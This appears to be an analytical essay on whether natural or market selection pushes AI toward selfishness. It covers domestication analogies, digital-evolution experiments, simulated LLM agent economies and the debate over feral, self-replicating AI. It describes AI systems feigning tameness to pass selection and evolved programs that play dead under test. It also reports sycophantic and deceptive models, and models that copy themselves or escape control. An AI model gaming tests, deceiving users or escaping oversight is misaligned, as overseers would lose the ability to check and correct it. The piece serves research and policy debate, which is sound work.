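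Dogs show how far breeding can move a species from its wild ancestor. People usually kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least don't breed from it, so aggression towards people greatly reduces a dog's chances of reproducing. The usual test of domestication is whether people control reproduction. House cats only partly pass, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think AI passes easily, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. AI now does more of the work of building AI, but people still control the computers, as Harris notes.

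Domestication has limits. Boudry points out that after thousands of years of breeding, dogs still bite occasionally and cattle still struggle against slaughter. He suggests that AI might be easier to domesticate, since it need not have a survival instinct to breed out.

AI development involves both kinds of breeding that Darwin described, methodical and unconscious. A company that trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons is selecting methodically. People who subscribe to the chatbot they most enjoy are selecting unconsciously, and so is a company that keeps whichever version holds its users longest. Boudry and Friederich mention unconscious selection mainly as Darwin's step from deliberate breeding to natural selection, but it deserves a larger place in their argument because it allows a harmful trait to build up under human control without anyone having wanted it.

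*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* accepts Boudry and Friederich's conclusion but warns that a chatbot may confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. An unconscious breeder could easily produce such a chatbot.

### The fox experiment

The best-known test of breeding for tameness began in 1959, when the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out to reproduce domestication in silver foxes. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, the experiment started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. In each generation, the researchers bred only the foxes that greeted a human experimenter in a friendly way, for example by wagging their tails. These were about 5% of males and 20% of females. They periodically brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding.

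Most of the original foxes were fearful, aggressive or both, but several generations later most sought out human contact, as *Human Social Evolution* recounts. They also had floppy ears, curly tails, shorter snouts, different coat patterns, less seasonal breeding and a less active stress-hormone system.

Selection this strict works quickly. Suppose tameness follows a bell curve and a third of the variation is heritable. Parents from the top 5% of males and top 20% of females would average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. Their offspring would keep a third of that advantage, or a little under 0.6 standard deviations. At this rate, ignoring the foxes from other farms, the average fox after four generations would be tamer than about 99% of the founders.

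*Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* summarises Lord and colleagues' objections to the usual account of these foxes. The founders came from farms, not from the wild, and some already had the physical traits that later accounts credit to selection for tameness. They were also few and unusually friendly, so chance could have made some of their other traits common. Lord and colleagues doubt that a general "domestication syndrome" exists, because they found no species that met their criteria for one. *Human Social Evolution* puts the foxes' earlier captivity at about 50 years, and *Fear and Foxes* traces some of their ancestors to Prince Edward Island in Canada.

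Defenders have answered some of these criticisms. Zeder argues that finding signs of the syndrome in the founders can't disprove that it exists. Wright and colleagues reply that the critics' review relied on assumptions taken from the fox experiment.

Foxes chosen for friendliness did become friendlier, though earlier breeding on farms may have already made them somewhat tamer. The dispute is mostly about whether selection for tameness also produced the physical changes, such as those in the ears and tails. The evidence for that is much weaker.

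For AI, there is more direct evidence that selecting for one trait can also change another. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer tone with the same content and trained five models on the results. The warmer models made more mistakes on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user also stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. Two models trained on cold versions of the same replies did about as well as the original models or better, so the training procedure itself probably didn't cause the extra mistakes.

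The warmer models scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics and refused harmful requests at similar rates, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. Darwin wrote that a breeder "can act only on external and visible characters", but a developer can overlook even visible ones if the tests don't measure them. The experiment altered each model only once, so it doesn't show what would happen over many generations of selection for warmth.

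### Could an AI pretend to be tame?

Unlike a fox, a capable AI might work out what the experimenter is looking for, and if it were selfish it could behave well until the selection was over. Hendrycks points out that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because some people behave well only when others might catch them.

Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI which understood its situation would try to subvert its own domestication. But they reply that an AI has no reason to hide selfish motives unless it already has some, so the objection may assume what Hendrycks set out to prove. For the process to be Darwinian, AIs would also have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

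A small example shows where their reply is right. Imagine 1,000 systems, of which 980 are tame, 10 are openly selfish and 10 are selfish but pretend to be tame. Developers remove nine of the openly selfish systems and none of the pretenders. Pretenders are now ten of the eleven remaining selfish systems, but still only about 1% of the population. Pretending saved them from removal but gave them no advantage over systems that really are tame. If they also had a 5% advantage in the market, they would need about 94 generations to reach half the population, so developers would have many chances to catch them.

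The reply offers less reassurance about where the ten pretenders came from. Selfish motives could arise by accident in training, or because they help with some other goal, and breeding would then fail to remove them. Researchers have started to measure one candidate for such a motive, reward-seeking, in current models. A pretender also doesn't need 94 generations to spread if a leading company happens to choose it as its next product, since millions of people could be using copies of it within days. Boudry and Friederich don't rule out such a catastrophe. They say only that natural selection would not cause it, and admit that this would be little consolation.

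### Aviation and nuclear power

Even if people are the breeders, competition might force them to breed dangerous systems. Boudry and Friederich respond with examples of two industries that became safer while companies competed.

Competition for passengers has helped make flying safer, because an airline that neglects safety risks its reputation and sometimes its existence. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Better engineering and regulation also helped. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although early critics expected competition to erode safety standards. Boudry attributes this mainly to public fear of radiation, which led to regulation that he considers excessive.

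These cases refute the claim that competition always makes technology more dangerous, but they don't show that competition made it safer. By Boudry's own account, most of the pressure to make nuclear power safer came from a frightened public and its regulators. Airline passengers bear much of the risk of the product they choose, whereas a company that buys a ruthless AI agent may leave other people to suffer the consequences. Competition also failed for decades to make cigarettes safe.

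Boudry and Friederich concede two important differences between AI and these industries. One is that AI could cause harm in many more ways, some of which nobody has thought of. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on known failures, such as loss of coolant, and on a few steps towards a bomb, such as uranium enrichment. Boudry and Friederich reply that AI's wide use also means that many different people will test it and select against its faults, and that this wider range of possible harms gives no reason to expect selfishness in particular.

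That reply holds only if the testers know what they have and their restrictions last. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative open model's documentation is, on average, about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives have documentation labelled as automatically generated. Google's Gemma licence prohibits certain uses, but developers of derivatives who change it most often switch to licences with no such restrictions, which can breach the original terms. These findings suggest that the original developer's control weakens over the generations, though none of this makes a model selfish.

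The other difference is that neural networks are opaque. Boudry and Friederich point out that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but it was not blind in the sense that favours selfishness. The comparison supports them only up to a point, because a poisonous potato makes people ill whether or not they are testing it. An AI that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, which makes its opacity a more serious problem.

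### Domesticated does not mean safe

If an army improves an AI weapon by keeping the deadliest versions, the weapon is fully domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because people control which versions get copied. It is still dangerous to whoever it targets. Some dog breeds are also dangerous because people selected them for dangerous traits, and these dogs sometimes attack their owners.

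Boudry argues that even hostile states have no use for an AI that pursues its own aims or turns on its makers. That is a good reason to think they won't deliberately breed one. But an army that selects for persistence and deception against an enemy could get a system that shows the same traits towards its own operators, much as Ibrahim and colleagues got models that made more errors when they trained them to be warmer.

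Boudry and Friederich do think that AI could become dangerous in the way Hendrycks describes if it went feral, escaping breeding and controlling its own copying. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined an army breeding the "ultimate soldier" by walling off a huge robot factory and letting millions of robots fight for control of it, with the winners building the next generation. People could also lose control of copying by accident. Boudry reports in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* that three scientists made a similar distinction in PNAS in 2026, between "breeder" scenarios and "ecosystem" scenarios in which nobody is in control. Boudry and Friederich add that AIs which escaped human control might plan their own evolution, in which case selection still wouldn't be blind, but people would no longer be the breeders.

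## What happens when programs evolve without a breeder?

Programs have evolved without a breeder for decades, but only in simulated worlds that their makers could switch off. These simulations provide the most direct evidence of how natural selection affects software. Biologists who now warn about AI take many of their examples from these simulations.

### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Tom Ray started the best-known of these worlds, Tierra, in January 1990. He wrote a program of 80 instructions that did nothing but copy itself, and put it in a block of computer memory. Every copy received a share of the processor's time. When the memory filled up, a routine named the reaper deleted programs, roughly in order of age. The computer occasionally changed the code at random so that copies varied, but Ray set no goal for the programs and did not score them.

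Shorter programs take less time to copy, so they tended to spread. Soon a program appeared that had only 45 instructions and had lost the code for copying itself. It ran a neighbour's copying code instead, which Tierra's rules allowed: programs could read and execute one another's instructions, but not overwrite them. These parasites couldn't reproduce without hosts, so they became rarer whenever they crowded the hosts out.

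Hosts evolved resistance, and some later programs exploited the parasites, which made copies of these programs when they ran their code. After the parasites died out, programs evolved that could copy themselves only among similar neighbours. A 27-instruction cheater then invaded these groups.

Tierra supports Hendrycks's claim that selection can produce selfish behaviour without selfish motives, because nobody designed the parasites and a 45-instruction program has no intentions. But the parasites could exist only because Ray let programs run one another's code, which suggests that the rules of an environment strongly influence whether selection favours exploitation.

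### Programs that played dead

Avida, which Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created in 1993, gives each program its own protected memory, so a program can't use a neighbour's code. Experimenters can reward programs with extra processor time for doing calculations. In a 2003 paper in *Nature*, Richard Lenski, Ofria and colleagues rewarded programs for performing any of nine logic operations, and the hardest operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only the hardest one, it evolved in none of 50. Selection produced the complex operation only when simpler steps were also rewarded, as one would expect from Godfrey-Smith's smoothness scale.

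Ofria later tried to stop a population from replicating any faster. He tested each new mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The replication rate stayed flat for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop replicating in response to them. Programs that multiplied quickly in the main population therefore looked dead in the test and were not deleted.

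When Ofria made the test inputs random, programs evolved that did the speed-boosting calculations only some of the time. A program that did them half the time had an even chance of passing. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates down each lineage in the main population and deleting any program that replicated faster than its ancestors.

Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues retell this story in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of cases in which evolution met the designer's measure of success without doing what the designer wanted. In another case, a researcher rewarded simulated creatures for moving fast, and they evolved into tall towers that fell over. An evolutionary program that was supposed to repair faulty sorting software made the software return an empty list, which counted as correct because nothing in it was out of order.

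The collection consists of anecdotes that researchers found surprising, so we can't use it to estimate how common such failures are. In most cases, a person wrote the scoring rule and a computer copied the high scorers, which is automated breeding. But Ofria's programs are also a warning to breeders, because they evolved to pass his test without understanding it.

Sara Mitri, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller (2009) observed something closer to deception in robots. The robots scored points for time spent near a food source and could shine a blue light. At first they flashed at random. Because successful robots gathered at the food, the light was brightest there, and other robots evolved to head towards it. But space around the food was limited, so a robot that revealed its position lost points to rivals. Over later generations the robots evolved to shine less while feeding.

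The robots never completely stopped giving off light near food. As the light became a poorer guide to food, rivals gained less from it, and selection for hiding it weakened. Concealment evolved because it helped robots feed, and the experimenters had scored feeding but not honesty. Competition doesn't always lead to concealment, and related robots evolved altruism under other conditions.

### Language-model agents under selection

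Researchers have since put language models into similar worlds. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* comes closest to a controlled test of selection. Its twenty agents all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, they answered an arithmetic question involving five-digit numbers. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, a new agent took its place, using a rewritten copy of a profitable agent's prompt.

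In one market, agents paid a fine for wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, agents paid for every token (a fragment of text) they produced, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Prompts in this second market evolved into instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", and in eight of its ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. Nobody told the agents the payment rules or whether their answers were right, so they couldn't have been planning for the market.

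In a third condition, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* removed agents at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, about half the increase in the market that fined mistakes. The change was not statistically significant, but it may mean that the model tends to write more careful prompts when asked to vary one. If so, selection may not explain all of the improvement in the market with fines.

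Other simulations let agents attack or help one another. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, placed 16 agents on a grid, where each had to pay some food every turn and died if it ran out. All of them ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Raising the food cost produced these results:

| Food cost per turn | Trades | Attacks | Survivors | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
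| 2 (first game) | 11 | 76 | 3 | 60 |
| 2 (second game) | 12 | 85 | 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks at moderate pressure, but this conclusion rests mostly on one game per setting and on counts that fall when agents die early. Attacks made up about 12% of actions in the first game at the lowest cost and 9% at the highest, so there is no clear sign that scarcity made the agents more violent.

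In another game, survival was easy and agents competed for mates. They made no attacks. This was also a single game, on a smaller grid and with other rules changed, so it's hard to say why they didn't attack.

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), five small open models lost energy for every token and were shut down when they ran out. They could gain energy by answering questions or receive it as a gift. When the prompt told each model to maximise its own energy, none gave any away in the main experiment. When the prompt told them to maximise the group's energy, 29% of one model's actions were donations, mostly to larger models that had run out. These donations sometimes caused it to shut down.

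In a separate experiment, Hansen and colleagues let models cancel the reward for a job while losing little themselves. Across all runs, only one model did this, four times, and only when its goal was its own energy.

### Why these agents are a poor test

Natural selection requires inheritance as well as death. The agents in the Energy Society had no offspring, and Pasichnyk's agents carried no strategies from one game to the next. These experiments therefore show how current models respond to a threat, but they can't show which behaviour would spread over many generations.

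The agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) reproduce, and their offspring inherit slightly altered personality traits. Agents can also share or steal energy. The paper reports cooperative norms and division of labour, but also theft. In one exchange, an agent announced that it was taking another five units of energy from a neighbour, and the neighbour replied that it was taking energy in self-defence. This happened at the third time step, before selection could have had much effect.

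The agents had already been trained on human writing about theft and self-defence. Pasichnyk compares training data to a "genetic memory" of human strategy. *Instrumental succession* compares training on human text to Lamarckian inheritance, because the phrases that people use most often become part of the model. An agent in a survival game may therefore be repeating what people do in such situations, or what they write about them.

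Behaviour also seems to vary a good deal between models. Pasichnyk cites an earlier simulation in which GPT-4o and Gemini agents had attack rates above 80% under scarcity, although the two studies may not count attacks in the same way. Tierra is a cleaner test because its first program contained nothing about parasites. To learn much about evolution from experiments with language models, researchers need to run them for many generations and include a comparison without selection.

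### Müller, Steels and Szathmáry on evolvable AI

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think that AI may soon evolve outside such enclosures. *Evolvable AI*, their April 2026 paper in *PNAS*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In the paper's "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In its "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment, as it did in Tierra.

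They expect ecosystem scenarios to produce cheating and manipulation. Like Farmer and Belin, they think AI could evolve faster than organisms because it can pass on acquired improvements. An AI agent can save what it has learned in a prompt, a memory file or a small set of extra weights, and its copies start with that knowledge. Agents could also borrow from unrelated lineages, as bacteria do. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, a language model might even identify an ability it lacks and search for the code.

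*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that an AI could harm people without being cleverer than them. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates mammals without any intelligence. AI systems and people also draw on some of the same resources, so a system that copied itself efficiently would eventually take some that people need.

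The remedy proposed in the announcement is centralised human control of AI reproduction, which "needs to be absolute and complete". On this view, imperfect control selects for AIs that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

That argument is right about the direction of selection, but "absolute" may be too strong. A population of a million feral systems might include 100 that are good at hiding. If each sweep removes 99% of the ordinary systems and half of the hiders, three sweeps raise the hiders' share of the population from 0.01% to more than 90%, but leave only about 13 systems. The hiders persist only if they at least double between sweeps.

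Vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching everyone. Imperfect control of AI systems can likewise work if it removes them faster than they multiply. That gets harder the longer they have to evolve better ways of hiding, so there is still a strong case for acting before any system escapes.

### The exchange with Boudry

Boudry replied in *PNAS* in July 2026 with a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which condenses his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves and thinks that some will probably escape one day. He disagrees with Müller and colleagues mainly about how soon that will happen.

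They see current research "edging closer" to an ecosystem, and their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that decide which agents reproduce. He is right, but Ofria also chose his test, and his programs still evolved to fool it.

Müller and colleagues object that Boudry's picture of breeding assumes central control. Users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions of an open model spread. Boudry replies that thousands of people with different tastes also bred dogs and medieval crops. He thinks this variety makes AIs less likely to converge on one selfish type. It probably does, but an ecosystem scenario could begin with a single lineage, and having more breeders increases the chance that one of them will lose control.

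Some of those breeders may want harmful traits. A platform may favour whatever holds attention, and a spammer may favour whatever gets past filters. Boudry compares them to tobacco companies that made cigarettes addictive. The harm is real, but it comes from human aims. Tracing it to those aims is useful because regulators can then identify someone to hold responsible.

The two sides also disagree about whether greater intelligence makes AI harder to control. Müller and colleagues point out that farmers selected for traits such as milk yield, which have little to do with whether a cow can escape human control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it escape. Boudry cites chess programs, which have far surpassed people and are as easy to control as ever. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it is weak evidence about agents that can write code and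 spend money.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding can fail, because developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic faults. If a system fails once in a million tasks, testers need about three million trials for a 95% chance of seeing it fail. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry returns to his earlier point that breeders managed without understanding genetics. But a dog's worst failure harms a few people, whereas a popular AI model may run millions of tasks a day.

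The dispute about deception is partly over what the word means. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive, because they continue stories in which deception makes sense. He adds that deception seems to hurt a model's chances of spreading, because developers retrain models they catch deceiving. Müller and colleagues reply that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives a system leverage over people, and that this leverage could help the system gain the ability to replicate.

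Boudry responds that a deployed model has nothing at stake, since its future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. This seems too strong, since a model that flatters users into keeping their subscriptions does spread by misleading them. But he is right that deception in a test is not by itself evidence of evolution. The warning about leverage from Müller and colleagues doesn't depend on treating it as such evidence.

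They note that AI models have already copied themselves in tests, and take this as evidence that the threat may be near. They acknowledge that the copying did not result from evolution, but think it makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that copying alone isn't enough for evolution, because exact copies don't vary. Small language models can replicate with variation and adapt under selection in a contained experiment, but the method Hintze tried on a larger model was not yet technically or economically practical. Selection also tends to reduce mutation rates, and a language model, unlike any organism, could reduce its own to zero and so stop evolving.

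These limits apply mainly to a model's weights. Every agent in the simulated market had identical weights, but the population still evolved through its prompts. Feral copies of one model could evolve this way too if they kept different instructions or memories. Hintze adds that current models are so large that their secret spread would be easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms may change that.

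Müller and colleagues had also asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while people have controlled AI from the start. They replied that he had misread the comparison. They meant that scientists knew the possible routes to a new animal-borne disease before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped every route, since many epidemiologists expected influenza to cause the next pandemic.

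They base their case for acting now on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that caution can also do harm. He blames caution for deaths from air pollution in countries that rejected nuclear power, and notes that even Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who criticises the principle, accepts it for irreversible catastrophes. Banning the release of self-replicating agents would sacrifice few known benefits, so both sides can support a ban without settling this dispute.

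If some systems did escape, Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AIs hunting the feral ones. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a parasite needs its host, and a feral AI might need only electricity and computers, which would make it a competitor instead. Boudry concedes in a footnote that our ancestors drove several species of large animals to extinction. He considers this an exception because humans were uniquely intelligent, whereas feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated ones.

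### Where to draw the line

Regulators can't act on a distinction between breeders and ecosystems unless they can tell which one they are looking at. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing the whole system around a model for five properties:

- whether it can create new instances of itself without human help
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
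- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting or merging its components
- whether something selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, user engagement or success at evading controls
- whether it can reach the outside world through browsers, cloud computers, robots or similar means

Developers of high-impact agents would keep lineage records of these inherited parts. Before release, they would also have to ensure that an agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, give each variant a signature they could revoke, and run shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions.

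The records are perhaps the most useful part of the proposal, because a regulator who sees only the latest version of an agent can't tell whether it has been getting harder to shut down. Ofria regained control of his programs only when he stopped relying on separate tests and followed each lineage within its population.

The proposal is less precise than its title suggests. Many ordinary agents already have a memory, compete for users and browse the web, so most of the five properties won't separate dangerous systems from common ones. Replication without human help is the important exception, but Rana and Singh don't say how to measure it. One possible measure is the average number of unapproved copies that each copy makes. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections. An outbreak dies out if the number is below one and tends to grow if it is above one.

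## Which traits do markets and users reward in AI today?

People still decide how many copies of a commercial AI system run. Their choices as users and buyers favour some models over others and, through competition, some developers too. A trait that helps a model spread can harm its developer, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people.

### Training models to win

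El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each item a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different biographies, all played by GPT-4o mini, each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both versions. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful.

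The trained models then competed against their untrained originals on 1,024 new items in each setting, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims. With text feedback, the results were:

| Setting | Model | Contests won | False content before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
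| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric, which El and Zou also count as harmful, rose from 27% to 30% of Qwen's campaign statements and from 23% to 25% of Llama's.

Most of these changes are small. In their abstract, El and Zou report a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. They pair it with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method, where deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, but in Llama's it fell by more than a quarter.

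Deception also can't explain most of the extra sales, unless GPT-4o missed many misleading pitches. Llama's pitches won 55.9% of their contests, 5.9 points more than half, and GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of the pitches as misleading. Even if every flagged pitch had won, instead of half of them, that would have added only 1.3 points. Most of the gain would have come from honest persuasion or from vague claims such as "high-quality materials". False claims would then be mostly a side effect of the training, and a seller could filter them out and keep most of its advantage.

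El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populism rose again. Election disinformation did not change on average, although the models gained more votes than before. So at least in that setting, models could gain votes without becoming less truthful.

It is unclear how much of the change came from the audience's preferences. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, but training on randomly chosen messages might also have made a model somewhat less accurate.

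Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. But neither they nor the simulated customers ever received a product, so they couldn't check the model's claims, such as its description of a watch case as silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented facts.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI unintentionally ran a similar experiment on the public. In April 2025, ChatGPT used mainly GPT-4o and had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to the model added a new reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been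 keeping flattery in check.

The updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users and released it.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

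User approval favoured the flattering version twice, first in training and then in the trial. This is close to Darwin's unconscious selection, since people rewarded answers they liked and nobody intended to produce a flattering model. OpenAI could reverse the result within days because it controlled every copy. It also promised to change what it selects for by treating problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when users like the model.

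### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts are evidence that some people felt strongly, but they came from only 381 accounts and don't measure how common those feelings were.

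OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update, and these users were asking for a different version, but the company had concerns about that one too. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI presented GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and publicly hoped it would die soon.

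*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Hendrycks had imagined an AI that survives by pleading with its users, but some users campaigned for GPT-4o because of its conversational style, without the model pleading. This style counts as selfish in his sense only if the attachment harmed those users, which can't be determined from social media posts.

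OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after first trying to do so. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though that figure understates its appeal if most users had no access to it. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some users tried to build their own versions.

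The campaign's more lasting effect may be on later models. OpenAI wrote that users' feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have improved personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Developers had carried warmth, one of GPT-4o's most popular traits, into its successors, so counting only copies of GPT-4o would miss the trait's survival. Warmth may bring other traits with it, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer also made them less accurate.

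### Who rewards reliability?

Business customers, courts and public opinion can all push in the other direction, although the evidence for this is less direct.

Companies that build a model into their work want it to keep behaving the same way. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, business and education customers can keep using some older models for a limited time while they adapt. Wu found that OpenAI still offered software developers a fixed version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months after retiring the model from ChatGPT. This suggests a demand for predictability, which is not quite the same as honesty, because a company could want an agent that misleads customers consistently.

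Liability targets dishonesty more directly. US law prohibits deceptive sales practices, so El and Zou think claims like the one about silicone could be illegal. In 1,000 of their contests, the trained Llama model won about 59 more sales than an even split and wrote about three more misleading pitches than before training. If a seller couldn't get the extra sales without the extra misleading pitches, the penalty for each of those pitches would have to equal the profit on nearly 20 sales to cancel the gain. A much smaller penalty would deter a seller that could filter out false claims and keep the extra sales.

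The law offers less protection when the harm falls on the public, as with disinformation on social media. Developers can limit some of this harm themselves. OpenAI blocked El and Zou from customising its models with their election data, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or engagement.

Concern for reputation probably contributed to the quick withdrawal of the flattering version of GPT-4o. As with airline safety, reputation encourages reliability best when the harm is visible and people know whom to blame. A business will usually notice if an agent sends out wrong invoices, but a user may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot response that encouraged a bad decision. So markets are likely to reward reliability when the buyer both suffers from a failure and recognises it, and much less when the failure is pleasant or affects somebody else.

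### When do unsafe developers win?

Selection can act on developers even if no company fails, because companies can imitate each other's practices. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled this process in *To regulate or not*. Their model is relevant to Hendrycks's claim that competition erodes safety.

In the model, pairs of developers race through a series of steps towards a large prize, such as dominance in some field of AI. They also earn a little at each step. Safe developers pay for precautions. Unsafe developers skip them, which saves money and makes them faster by a factor of s, but they have a probability p of a disaster that wipes out their earnings. An unsafe developer who is caught also loses that step's income. Developers tend to imitate whoever earns the most.

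When the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else, and the results follow from some simple algebra. Let 1 stand for what a safe developer earns per step, on average, against another safe developer. Then:

- Two unsafe developers each earn (1 − p)s, because they finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only if there is no disaster.
- An unsafe developer racing a safe one earns 2(1 − p)s, because it takes the whole prize instead of half. The safe developer earns almost nothing.

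Developers are collectively better off being safe if 1 > (1 − p)s, or p > 1 − 1/s. But safety spreads more easily than recklessness only if safe developers earn more than reckless ones against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. That requires 1 + 0 > 2(1 − p)s + (1 − p)s, or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%:

- Above 78%, disasters are so likely that developers choose safety without any rules.
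- Between 33% and 78%, unsafe practices spread although developers would earn more if everyone were safe. Regulation helps here.
- Below 33%, unsafe practices spread and developers earn more because of them. Regulation that enforces safety reduces welfare as the model measures it.

That measure of welfare is the developers' average earnings. Han and colleagues also considered disasters that harm other developers, which did not change the short-race results, but they did not count harm to the public. If each disaster also cost outsiders ten times what a safe developer earns, recklessness would be worse for society whenever p was above about 4%, but it would still spread whenever p was below 78%. For catastrophic risks, regulation therefore helps over a much wider range of p than in the original figures.

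The model also shows why modest fines may fail. In one of the paper's examples, the prize is worth 100 per step and ordinary income only 4, so losing a step's income hardly matters to a developer that expects to win. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators in a short race need to control speed. More competitors make the problem worse, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

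In long races, steady income matters more than the distant prize, so safe developers usually do better unless disasters and detection are both unlikely. In some of these races, developers are too cautious, and welfare in the model rises if regulators monitor them less.

Nobody has measured s or p for real AI companies, and the leading ones have both a growing income and a large possible prize. So a regulator can't use the model to determine which of these situations applies to AI. The model does show that the claim "competition erodes safety" is too general, since the result depends on how long the race is, how much time developers save by cutting corners and who bears the harm from a disaster.

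### Anthropic's pause commitment

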